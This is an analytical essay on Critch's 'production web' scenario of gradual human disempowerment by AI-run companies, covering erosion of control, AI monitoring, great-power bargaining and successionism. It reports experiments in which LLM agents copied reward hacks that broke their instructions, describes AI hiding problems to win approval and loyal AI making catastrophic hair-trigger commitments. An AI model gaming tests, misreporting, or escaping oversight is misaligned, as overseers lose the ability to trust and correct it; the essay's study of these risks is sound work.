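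People ignore warnings that come too often. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug-safety alerts from hospital software. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so the doctors weren't necessarily being careless. An AI adviser that warned its board about everything would probably be ignored too. A capable one should account for this by saving its strongest warning for a threat to the directors' lives.

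Exxon received accurate advice about global warming and didn't change course. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) judged 63 to 83 percent of the warming projections that scientists at Exxon and later ExxonMobil made or reported between 1977 and 2003 to be accurate. The company's executives still spent years casting doubt on climate science in public. Their advisers were competent and worked for them, but the harm was decades away and would mostly fall on other people. A danger that would kill the executives themselves within ten years would give them a much stronger reason to listen. The Exxon case would be a better guide if the first harm reached strangers and the executives could expect to be safe for another 30 years.

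The advisers may also miss some dangers. One participant suggested that companies might build AI that excels at commercially useful work but is poor at foreseeing slow political and economic dangers, which are hard to learn about from training data. Such a system could seem perfectly aligned for years and fail in ways that showed only over decades. Humans have already described this problem in some detail, so the usual reply, that humans can't see the problem if such an AI can't, isn't quite right. But even an adviser with little political insight could notice that the planet was getting hotter.

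The defender in the same debate claimed that companies can't wait for human decisions. He also expected leaders who turned down a disempowering arrangement to lose their positions to those who accepted it. He thought the people left in charge would be those who cared most about surviving the next few months, and that they would feel powerful even as AI took over more of their decisions. The critic replied that he had never asked leaders to make the decisions themselves. They could leave everything to an AI that represented them, and would need to ask for advice only about the arrangement itself. If a board spent two days a year on that, it would take about half a percent of the board's time, and the company could keep operating in the meantime.

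### How control could slip away

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an "erosion of control" in which people give up authority through many small decisions that each save time or money. For example, suppose a company supplies electricity, water and fertilizer to ten million people, and a nine-member board directs it on behalf of 200,000 shareholders.

The board never had complete control. One commenter on gradual disempowerment observed that even a majority of citizens in a democracy can't reliably force a particular company to switch off a data center. Another replied that a large enough majority could pass a law if people cared enough. The test of control here is whether the directors could still change the company's course if they all wanted to.

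The company first delegates emails and paperwork to its AI, then the management of projects, and later that of departments and supply chains. It does so because the AI's work is cheaper and better, which requires no misalignment. The board could reverse the delegation within weeks while the old managers are still around.

**Opacity.** The AI now signs 50,000 contracts a day. A director who read one every five minutes for eight hours would cover 96, about 0.2 percent, so she relies on summaries that the AI writes. If the AI is aligned with her, she may understand the company better than directors do today, because the summaries are honest and she can ask follow-up questions. If it is trying only to win her approval, she may not learn about problems until it is too late to fix them. Opacity makes misalignment harder to detect, though it doesn't cause it.

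She could ask a second AI to check the first. Suppose each fails to report a serious danger 5 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both will fail to report it in one case out of 400. If similar training gave them the same flaw, both could fail in as many as one case in 20. She can also send someone to measure the river's temperature.

Owners and officials could lose control by becoming dependent on AI. Managers and engineers could retire without being replaced, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to lose the skills they would need to take back control. This can also happen with aligned AI. The system might recommend keeping a trained crew and some manual valves, but the board could reject that advice to save money.

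**Stopping becomes more harmful as dependence grows.** Once ten million people rely on the company for water, switching it off could kill many of them. Aghion and Tirole's model sets the value of doing nothing at zero, so a boss rejects any proposal he expects to lose from. Suppose the AI proposes an expansion with a 98 percent chance of a gain worth 100 and a 2 percent chance of a loss worth 10,000. The expected loss is 102, so the board should refuse if doing nothing is worth zero. But if refusing means shutting the company down, for a loss of 500, the expansion is the less bad choice.

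That dilemma arises only if the board's one alternative is to switch the AI off. A board with an aligned AI can tell it to keep the water running and drop the expansion, so the board still has control even if it can't safely switch the AI off. The harm from stopping matters most when the AI won't accept a change of instructions, which is a failure of alignment.

Armies can also depend on AI without losing control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a modern force without AI would be outmatched, so governments would have to rely on automated defenses, and they conclude that this helps to leave "effective control in the hands of AIs." That conclusion doesn't follow from dependence alone. Armies have depended completely on fuel for a century, and generals still decide where the tanks go. Generals who depend on drones would lose control of them only if the drones stopped following orders.

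At the physical defense stage, the company posts robot guards at its plants to keep out thieves and saboteurs. In Critch's story, humanity can no longer intervene at this stage. But guards aligned with the owners will let the owners in. The directors would be locked out only if the guards were misaligned or someone had told them to keep the directors out.

The second possibility worries Duvenaud too. He pointed out that if someone announced on the radio today that he was the new president, people could call soldiers they knew to check. With an automated army, only a few people might have administrator access, and nobody else could easily tell who was in charge. A group like that could take over a country, or a company's plants, and leave every official and shareholder with a title but no control. That might be a catastrophe for everyone outside the group, but its members would still need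 breathable air and would have aligned machines that could help them preserve it.

The last stage could also happen without a misbehaving machine or a human usurper, if owners lock themselves out on purpose. A company that can't change its plans is a more dependable trading partner, so a board could adopt a charter that tells the AI to expand production for 50 years and to ignore later amendments unless every shareholder agrees. Even if only nine directors had to agree, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of blocking a change, it would pass only 39 percent of the time. With 200,000 shareholders, it would have virtually no chance of passing.

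The AI would then follow the charter and ignore the living owners. By Christiano's definition it wouldn't be aligned with them, since it wouldn't be trying to do what they want, even though nobody had made a technical mistake. This is the clearest case of the co-author's worry about AI that serves institutions, but also the one where the critic's remedy has the best chance of working. The owners would have to sign the charter while they were still in control, and any competent adviser would warn them against it. They could also reassure their trading partners without giving up all control, for instance by letting a court reopen the charter if the company's operations endangered human life.

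## Could rival powers with aligned AI still ruin the planet together?

A government that keeps control of its AI must still deal with rival governments that control theirs. All of them might have honest advisers and want to survive, yet each might refuse to limit its industry unless the others did too. Carl Shulman explained why he doubted this would end in extinction in the 2021 discussion under Critch's essay.

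### A few governments with a great deal to lose

Shulman first argued that only a few parties would have to agree. He put annual output at more than $40 trillion for the United States, its NATO allies and Japan combined, and more than $14 trillion for China, out of a world total above $130 trillion. Their combined share would be about 42 percent, but his world total seems to be adjusted for local prices while the other figures aren't. At market exchange rates, the world economy was about $85 trillion in 2020, which makes the share closer to two-thirds. He added that the AI and computing industries are even more concentrated.

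These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe, they would warn that war or unregulated AI havens could kill everyone, including the top leadership. The advisers would also help each government suppress any company or corporate AI that tried to overthrow it. A handful of powers could force a slowdown internationally. Shulman thought they were few enough to bargain with one another, and rich enough to give up a lot and still stay ahead of everyone else.

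He expected them to treat the danger more like nuclear war than like climate change, where much of the harm falls on other people decades later. The better comparison depends on how fast energy use grows. If it doubled every year, waste heat would raise warming from less than 1°C to about 12°C in roughly four years, so the leaders who allowed it would probably still be alive to experience it. At 3 percent growth a year, the same change would take about a century, and leaders would have the same excuses they have now.

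Shulman allowed for one exception. The great powers might lose control if AI let tiny firms or countries match them in AI or in weapons of mass destruction before they could block it. A small country could rarely catch up through growth alone. Suppose it has 1 percent as much industry as the great powers and doubles it every year, while they grow by 98 percent a year because they accept some limits. It would need about 460 years to catch up. If they stopped growing altogether, it would need less than seven. The great powers would therefore have plenty of time to deal with a holdout under a mild limit, but not under a complete halt. A small country that copied the best AI or built a cheap and terrible weapon could match them without first catching up in industry.

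Critch asked whether Shulman was ruling out a race to the bottom between American and Chinese cultures, which Critch gave at least a 10 percent chance. Shulman wasn't ruling it out. He thought the two powers might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, although they probably wouldn't. But he found it very hard to imagine competition among corporate boards killing everyone without an extreme failure of alignment in both companies and governments.

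### Five blocs and one limit

In a simple model of bargaining between the great powers, five blocs control all the world's heavy industry, and each either accepts or refuses a limit on its waste heat and land use. A bloc that accepts loses 2 percent of its growth. The Earth stays habitable if no more than one bloc refuses, and becomes unlivable otherwise. Each bloc scores 100 if the Earth stays habitable and 0 if it doesn't, minus 2 if that bloc accepts the limit.

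| Other blocs that refuse | Score if this bloc accepts | Score if it refuses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 100 | Refuse |
| 1 | 98 | 0 | Accept |
| 2, 3 or 4 | −2 | 0 | Refuse |

If one bloc refuses the limit and four accept it, nobody gains by switching. The bloc that refuses would lose 2 by accepting, and any of the other four would lose everything by refusing. Universal refusal is also stable, because a bloc that accepted alone would bear the burden of the limit and still lose the planet. Universal acceptance isn't stable, because any one bloc could refuse alone without doing any damage.

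The blocs can escape universal refusal if four of them agree to accept the limit together. Each of the four then goes from 0 to 98. They don't need a court to enforce the agreement, because a bloc that broke it would destroy itself along with the others. Even three blocs could start the process, because if the remaining two could see that the three had accepted, either could save itself by joining.

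A bloc can also have reason to accept the limit while unsure what the others will do. If exactly one other bloc refuses, its own choice decides whether everyone lives, so it should accept whenever it sees more than a 2 percent chance of that happening. If it knows nothing about the other four and considers every number of refusals from zero to four equally likely, that chance is 20 percent.

The blocs would mainly disagree about which of them gets to refuse the limit. If output doubles every year without the limit, the bloc that refuses will be about 11 percent larger than each of the others after ten years. A bloc could try to secure this advantage by committing itself to refuse whatever happens, which would leave the others no better option than to accept the limit. But if two blocs did this at the same time, they would ruin everyone.

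In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for a game in which six players pay into a shared pool and risk losing their savings if the pool falls short of a target. When the risk is high enough but below 100%, the game has two kinds of stable outcome. Either nobody pays anything, or the players hit the target exactly.

### A thousand companies

Suppose there are 1,000 equal companies instead of five blocs, and the Earth becomes unlivable if more than 200 refuse the limit. The same two kinds of outcome are stable, but the bad one is much harder to leave. If every company starts out refusing, at least 800 have to accept the limit to keep the Earth livable.

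A company's own choice matters only if exactly 200 of the others refuse. If it considers every number from 0 to 999 equally likely, the chance of that is 0.1 percent, a twentieth of the chance that would make accepting the limit worthwhile. An owner who valued survival at more than a thousand times the cost of the limit would still accept it, and many people might value survival that much. But with a million companies, the owner would have to value survival at a million times the cost.

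Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found that group size made a large difference in simulations with AI-written strategies. They had three language models write programs for playing several games, instructing them to be selfish in some cases and to help the group in others. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever set-ups earned more. In a game about harvesting a resource that regrows, groups of four ended up at 91 percent and groups of 64 at 15 percent, on a scale from the worst possible result (0) to the best (100). In small groups, a few teams of cooperators did so well that other users copied them. However, the programs couldn't talk to one another, and no authority could punish them.

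In the game above, a government can make acceptance the better choice for every company, whatever the others do, by imposing a fine of 3 for refusing. The decision then returns to a few governments, where Shulman thought it belonged. If advisers told the governments that loosen their rules in Critch's story that they were in the five-bloc game, four of those governments would have a strong reason to tighten the rules again.

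### Loyal AI that bargains badly

One participant in the 2021 discussion offered Shulman a counterexample that built on the "flash wars" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In that story, two countries deter each other by promising to annihilate the enemy at the first sign of an attack. One country's detection system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. Critch told one version with automatic retaliation and another with human officers under public orders to retaliate.

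In the participant's version, the AI is mostly loyal. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems, wrongly believing the systems are very good at making them. The systems make hair-trigger commitments, tell their leaders about them, and persuade the leaders in good faith that this is the best strategy and won't end in catastrophe. Then something triggers the commitments, and the fighting moves too fast for people to intervene, or the leaders decide their best hope is to keep trusting the systems. Neither side's AI can be sure how far the other will go, and both sides fight on until humanity dies out or cannot recover.

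Here, the dispute is between armed powers over which of them can refuse to give way. A country benefits from committing itself to a position first if its rival hasn't already done the same, so an AI trying hard to serve that country might recommend doing so.

Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He expected any AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction to be reasonably good at forecasting the risk. He conceded that bargaining could still fail and destroy both sides, but thought this shouldn't surprise leaders, because their AI should have been giving them well-calibrated forecasts.

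The participant was less sure. Leaders might see their systems do well in many other areas and assume they were good at this too, especially if a rival was about to deploy its own. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders did judge their systems correctly, that might be because researchers had spent years building ways to test how AI behaves in conflicts, which is the work Critch wanted more people to do.

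Accurate forecasts may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe either. Suppose an adviser correctly reports that a policy of instant retaliation carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. A president with four years left in office might accept that risk, and so might every successor. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 39 percent.

I think the counterexample weakens Shulman's general claim somewhat, but it gives much less support to the production-web scenario. A flash war kills people before anyone can reconsider, whereas companies that use up farmland and heat the oceans take years to do so, and their owners' advisers can measure the damage and repeat the warning. Critch noted that slow wars leave more time for someone to propose peace, though he also imagined one in which both sides reluctantly keep building killer robots until nobody is left.

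### Does good behavior add up?

Nobody can yet test the superintelligent advisers in Shulman's argument, but researchers have tested whether today's models produce good results as a group when each follows sensible instructions.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, put four copies of a model in charge of four households that shared an energy reserve. They told each copy to keep its own household supplied throughout the run, and warned it that drawing heavily on the reserve could leave less for everyone later. The copies couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken. The reserve refilled fastest when it was about half full.

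When the reserve could refill as fast as the households needed, all three model families tested sustained it. In the scarcest condition, the households needed 11 kilowatt-hours per round, but the reserve could replace at most about 9.2. Ignoring losses, the households could have closed the gap if each gave up about 5 percent of its nighttime electricity. Instead, the models emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, and more than 90 percent of the resulting shortfall came in the last 12 of 24 rounds.

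Selfishness doesn't explain why the models ran down the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a purely self-interested household would have preserved it if it valued each round at 95 percent of the one before, but would have run it down at 90 percent. The models acted like the more impatient household, although they were told to think about later rounds. In an earlier experiment, GovSim (2024), models shared fisheries and pastures. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), few of them sustained the resource, and most of the failures came from poor reasoning about long-term consequences.

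These results don't rule out Shulman's reply, since an AI that reasoned better about the future might have saved the reserve. But Huynh and colleagues found that models can identify the more profitable choice and still not act on it. In their game, six players each start with 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds toward a shared target of 120. When asked separately, three of the five models could usually identify whether contributing or keeping the money had the higher expected value at a given level of risk. They still contributed almost the same amount at low risk as at high risk.

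That habit happened to serve them well when the risk was high. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each paid exactly their fair share and always reached the target. But when Huynh and colleagues replaced one of the six with Qwen3-235B, which usually stopped paying in the last round, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which tended to pay a little extra, made up for the same partner's missing payments. Five blocs that had already let one member refuse would, like the Gemini group, have no margin left for a mistake.

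AI models gain more from cooperation when they can make binding deals. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games that give each player an incentive to exploit the others, and instructed them to maximize their own points. Without any help, the models got about 7 percent of the available gain from cooperation. They got about 70 percent when a mediator could act for those who chose to delegate, and about 80 percent when they could sign contracts that rewarded players for cooperating. Even with contracts available, everyone defecting was still a stable outcome.

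The experimenters' software enforced those contracts automatically. Nothing comparable enforces agreements between the United States and China, so the result applies better to companies within one country than to nuclear powers. Rival powers would have to rely on agreements that each side has an interest in keeping, like the pact of four blocs.

A rule can also fail because agents learn from one another that breaking it works. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, using six frontier models. The agents solved programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test, but agents could report the fault. In one experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of their members'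 work. After a teammate's cheat appeared there as "accepted," 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw one in the record still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings from honest teammates worked better when nobody had marked the cheat as accepted. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 when one teammate posted a warning, and 2 when the team got a second warning.

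Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbors. One agent in each network was designed to cheat in every round, and 64 others were always honest. Cheating rose from 11 percent of agents to 30 percent over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, while the rest cheated 2 percent of the time. On the networks' second problem, every agent followed the rule.

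The agents in these experiments disobeyed their instructions, which is a failure of alignment that testing a single agent would mostly miss. If a bloc's AI systems saw a rival's factories exceed the limit without penalty, they might start exceeding it too, even against their own government's orders. But Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and one kind of task, and suggests that differences in training may partly explain the result. If training can produce that much resistance, a government could require the same resistance from any AI that runs a power plant.

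### What governments and companies did in 2026

Shulman's argument also assumes that governments will restrain powerful AI companies over dangers well short of extinction. The United States did so in June 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before it could export its Mythos and Fable models or let foreigners, including its own employees, use them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Two weeks later OpenAI, also under government pressure, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to customers the government had vetted.

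A government made a leading company switch off its best products by sending one letter, without a war. But people didn't need Claude Fable 5 to survive, as they need the companies that officials face in Critch's scenario. The episode therefore supports Shulman's view that governments can act early, but it gives little evidence about whether they could still act once people depend on a company to survive.

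It is weaker evidence that they would act wisely or for long. The Commerce Department ended the controls on June 30, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the aftermath as a fragile truce. The government cited national security, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials weren't very alarmed by the models and were punishing Anthropic, which had tried to keep some safeguards on military uses of Claude. A government that uses such powers to punish its opponents may also spare a dangerous company that it likes.

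Secrecy would also make it harder for rival powers to agree on a limit. In the five-bloc game, three blocs can draw in a fourth only if it can see that they have accepted the limit. The US government did not publish its order to Anthropic. It also didn't publish a framework for frontier models that it calls voluntary and reportedly completed in early August, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. China can't check whether American companies are obeying unpublished rules.

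The temptation to refuse limits was also visible. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the American restrictions could slow innovation and let Chinese competitors win. A bloc's own industry would make the same argument against any limit its rivals hadn't accepted, and it's a good argument if the rivals never will.

Some company leaders have asked for limits that would also bind their competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside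 the companies. Under these laws, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that the companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves.

Sacks could be right about the motive, since established companies can afford evaluators more easily than new ones. But companies would also ask for a law if each were willing to accept a limit that bound the others too. We can't tell from their support which explanation is true, and they have given up little for it so far.

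In a race where output doubled every year, waiting the proposed 60 to 90 days just once would leave a company 11 to 16 percent behind a rival that didn't wait, much more than the 2 percent in the five-bloc game. An American law could impose the delay on every company in the United States, but Chinese developers could carry on unless their government adopted something similar.

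## Do all owners want an Earth fit for everyone?

Laws and treaties that limit industry depend on people in power who want the Earth to stay habitable. Critics of the production-web scenario mostly assume that owners and officials want this, because they need air and food like everyone else. But some owners and officials might think it acceptable for AI to replace humanity. Others might be content to live in a sealed shelter while the people outside died.

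### Owners who accept extinction

Critch made human replacement central to his account in 2024. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he used *successionism* to mean accepting machines as humanity's successors, even while foreseeing that they will cause human extinction within our lifetimes. He expects 1 to 10 percent of people to go along willingly with an economy that no longer serves humans. He thinks the process will make those people steadily more powerful, until they die too and AI systems replace them.

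This gives Critch a new answer to Christiano, who asked why an aligned company would let its shareholders die. The AI might be obeying shareholders who don't much mind. Critch concludes that making AI obedient won't prevent this kind of extinction.

Critch lists six attitudes that can lead to successionism. Some people are so angry about what humans have done to the environment or other species that they want humanity punished. Others would sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, an AI they love, or AI systems they think of as humanity's children. Critch also includes people who care only about their own or their tribe's goals, whom he compares to tobacco companies, and people fixated on the short term, whom he compares to oil executives who ignore global warming. He adds that successionists can work together without telling one another which kind they are.

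The tobacco and oil comparisons fit Critch's definition poorly, because a tobacco executive doesn't have to smoke and an oil executive can expect to die before the worst of the warming. Such people would harm strangers for money, but most would presumably object once the harm threatened their own lives. If Critch's 1 to 10 percent includes many of them, the share who would accept extinction even then is smaller than that.

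### How common is successionism?

Critch thinks that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, feel okay with causing human extinction to serve other goals. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive. The people who discuss extinction with him aren't a random sample of the field, and no published survey seems to have asked AI researchers about this.

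Some people do defend the view in public. Ginevra Davis argued in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* (2026) that humans are an intermediate step toward machine intelligence. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium about building a "Worthy Successor," though one speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that successionist ideas have gained momentum, but some of their supporters explicitly oppose destroying people.

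Elon Musk's opinion matters more than most because he controls rockets, factories and an AI developer. In 2014 he said he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. On October 5, 2026, he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader." The AI researcher Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines (Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*).

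The post doesn't say what should happen to people afterward, and Musk has since sounded more protective of them. According to 凤凰网's Chinese report on a podcast interview, *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), he declined to describe humanity as only a bootloader. He argued that civilization needs people as a backup because they have proved reliable on Earth and digital superintelligence hasn't.

In a 2025 interview, the investor Peter Thiel hesitated for some time before agreeing that the human race should survive (Torres, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, 2025). He then said he wanted people to be able to change their whole bodies. Torres, a fierce critic of such views, argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that many people who reject successionism still want transformed humans, such as minds uploaded to computers, to replace our biological species.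 If that is right, some owners may care little about the atmosphere because they don't expect to need it.

A more popular view in AI circles is that people should survive but let a benevolent AI run the world. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, calls this "handoverism" and found it common in San Francisco, while successionism seemed rare. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate, which isn't based on a survey, that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover. Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic favors one. Supporters of a handover want people to live, so they don't belong in Critch's 1 to 10 percent. They could still contribute to extinction by mistake if they handed control of everything to an AI they had misjudged and couldn't take it back.

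Polls suggest that the public strongly opposes both views, although none of those cited here included a direct question about accepting extinction. FLI's *AI Principles* (2026) is a poll of 1,004 likely US voters for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. In it, 80 percent preferred a statement that began "AI should serve people, not replace them," and 10 percent preferred the alternative, which favored fast development and light regulation. The first statement also included promises of privacy, protection for children and accountable companies, so some people may have chosen it for those reasons.

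*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 59 percent of about 2,000 American adults polled by Blue Rose Research rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) accuses the firm of slanting an earlier AI survey, partly by testing a political ad that made an unfounded claim about job losses.

### Does the majority have enough power?

One commenter on Critch's essay said that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power. The commenter expected that getting them to agree that extinction was coming, and on which policy would prevent it, would be harder. AI could help with both, and there would be time to use that help if the process takes years.

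Opposing extinction doesn't guarantee that people will act early. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters. In the poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. Voters may have more immediate worries, or may doubt that politicians can do anything about the risk.

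Delay would be dangerous even if successionists were few. Suppose they own 10 percent of industry and double their energy use every year, while everyone else freezes theirs at today's level. The successionists would use as much energy as everyone else after just over three years, and their waste heat would bring warming to about 12°C after a little more than 13 years. If they started with 1 percent, warming would reach that level in almost 17 years. The majority could easily stop them at first, but it would get harder each year.

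In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson considers how the number of successionists could also grow. Competition rewards people who deploy AI, and those people may adopt beliefs that justify doing so. After decades of this, countries might come to see their own AI systems as superior beings and think it worth racing to preserve them.

Davidson finds cultural change on that scale unlikely. Cultures often change because older generations die, but he expects people to live much longer, and people with long and very comfortable lives have more to lose. A co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper thought Davidson underestimated how far culture shapes what people want, and gave the example of anonymous social media accounts, run by people with almost no money, that influence what Musk thinks.

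### Critch's remedy

Critch proposes strengthening the human economy, his name for industries such as healthcare that serve people and not machines. Businesses that depend on living customers have a commercial reason to lobby for policies that keep people alive. He describes the goal as "regulatory capture on the part of humanity," with humans as the special interest group. He also supports laws that require human involvement in industry and social movements that help people enjoy being alive.

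He cofounded a healthcare company that uses AI to gather patients' records and help patients prepare for appointments. He thinks medicine is a good place to learn how AI can look after people while respecting their consent. He also expects the United States and China to be less alarmed by each other's progress in medicine than by progress in weapons, or in education and entertainment, which can carry propaganda.

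A commenter asked how humans could keep regulators on their side without any economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they couldn't. They must keep some power over machines, and as the final customers of healthcare they still have some.

Another commenter expected anything made only for humans to become too small to matter. Healthcare, for example, makes up about 18 percent of the US economy. If it grew tenfold while everything else grew a hundredfold, its share would fall to about 2 percent. Small industries can still be influential. American farms receive generous subsidies despite producing less than 1 percent of national output, but they get them from politicians who need votes.

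Healthcare companies also need patients who can pay. If most people had no income, these companies might make nearly all their money from a few thousand rich customers, whom they could treat in a shelter. Critch's remedy could help people only while they still have some power to use.

### Power in a few hands

Davidson argues that if AI is aligned, gradual disempowerment would leave a few people with most of the power rather than take it from everyone. Once AI does the work, income goes to owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, developers could make so many copies that wages might fall to roughly what the systems cost to run, and governments could tax anything above that. By his count, dozens of people control the leading countries and AI companies, few enough to make a deal once truthful AI had warned them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned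 AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

One of the paper's co-authors replied that leaders might knowingly trade the future away. For example, a leader could accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterward, and others would have to make similar deals to keep up. This is a plausible way for humans to lose control eventually, but the leader would still need somewhere to live during that time.

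The place where owners survive doesn't have to be outdoors. Davidson says that, at worst, leaders could have their brains scanned or go into a bunker during a fierce economic or military contest, then control whatever their AI systems had won.

### What a shelter would need

Nobody has kept people alive for long in a fully closed environment. From 1991 to 1993, eight people lived in Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse complex of about 1.3 hectares in Arizona. They grew roughly four-fifths of their food. But microbes in the soil used oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. After 16 months, oxygen had fallen from 21 percent of the air to about 14 percent, and the managers pumped more in. Outside generators supplied the complex's electricity throughout.

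A shelter on a damaged Earth would be easier to sustain, because it could take in air, water and minerals from outside and clean them. Growing food would use most of its energy. One person's crops need about 10 kilowatts of light, and lamps turn roughly half their electricity into light, so each person would need about 20 kilowatts of electricity, before counting cooling. A thousand people would need about 20 megawatts, much less than a large data center uses.

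The owner of a shelter would also need medicines, spare parts and maintenance machines, all from an economy run by AI. The shelter could keep out heat and poison, but it would make its owner more dependent on AI. If the companies outside stopped obeying the owner, they could cut off the supplies or build a factory on the site.

Moving off the Earth would be harder. Nobody has spent more than 437 days in space at a time, and nobody knows whether children would develop normally in the weak gravity of the Moon or Mars. Even an Earth 12°C warmer would have normal gravity, plenty of water and an atmosphere that blocks most radiation. People could probably still go outside in the coldest regions. A colony elsewhere would be a better refuge only if the Earth became far worse than that.

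Shelters could also make leaders less willing to protect the planet. In the five-bloc game, a leader with no shelter should accept the limit if doing so has more than a 2 percent chance of saving the planet. If life in a shelter is worth 90 and a habitable Earth 100, saving the planet gains the leader only 10, and the necessary chance rises to 20 percent. A bloc that knew nothing about the others' plans would put the chance at exactly 20 percent, so with any better shelter it should refuse the limit.

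### Mass death with survivors

If a few thousand people lived in working shelters while everyone else died, more than 99.999 percent of humanity would be dead, but humans would not be extinct. A common rule of thumb in conservation genetics is that a population needs at least 50 breeding members to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to stay healthy in the long term. Frozen eggs and sperm could make up for smaller numbers.

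The survivors could still die out later. If a shelter has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, it has about a 63 percent chance of failing within a century. If there are ten such shelters, they fail independently, and nobody rebuilds them, the chance of losing all ten over the same century is about 1 percent. That chance would be much higher if all ten relied on the same AI system or the same supplier of parts.

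Owners would save little by letting everyone else die. Growing food indoors for eight billion people would take about 160 terawatts, eight times the energy humanity uses now. By the time waste heat had warmed the planet by 12°C, industry would be using about 1,050 times as much energy as humanity does now, so an owner with 1 percent of that energy could power farms for everyone. The farms might cover 400,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of California, and people would also need cooled buildings. Someone would have to start building years before the heat became deadly.

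## What has to be true for the extinction story to work?

A few survivors in a shelter would be enough to prevent human extinction, so the production-web story requires more than a ruined planet. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make this point about AI disasters in general. People live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why all efforts to intervene, adapt and survive would fail. They also recommend separating the assumptions a scenario needs from those that only make it more likely or more severe.

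For the production web, six conditions are in question:

1. AI-run companies can repair and expand themselves without human workers.
2. The wishes of people who want to live no longer steer those companies.
3. Governments do not stop the damage in time.
4. Industry grows to several hundred times its present size.
5. Enough of that growth happens on Earth, before industry moves into space.
6. Nobody is both able and willing to shelter a group of survivors.

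### Which conditions are essential?

Companies that still needed human technicians would break down as the technicians died, and would stop producing waste heat. Only damage that outlasts the factories, such as carbon dioxide in the air or poison in the soil, could keep killing people. Known fossil fuel reserves probably hold too little carbon to make the whole Earth unlivable, so the extinction story almost requires a machine economy that can sustain itself.

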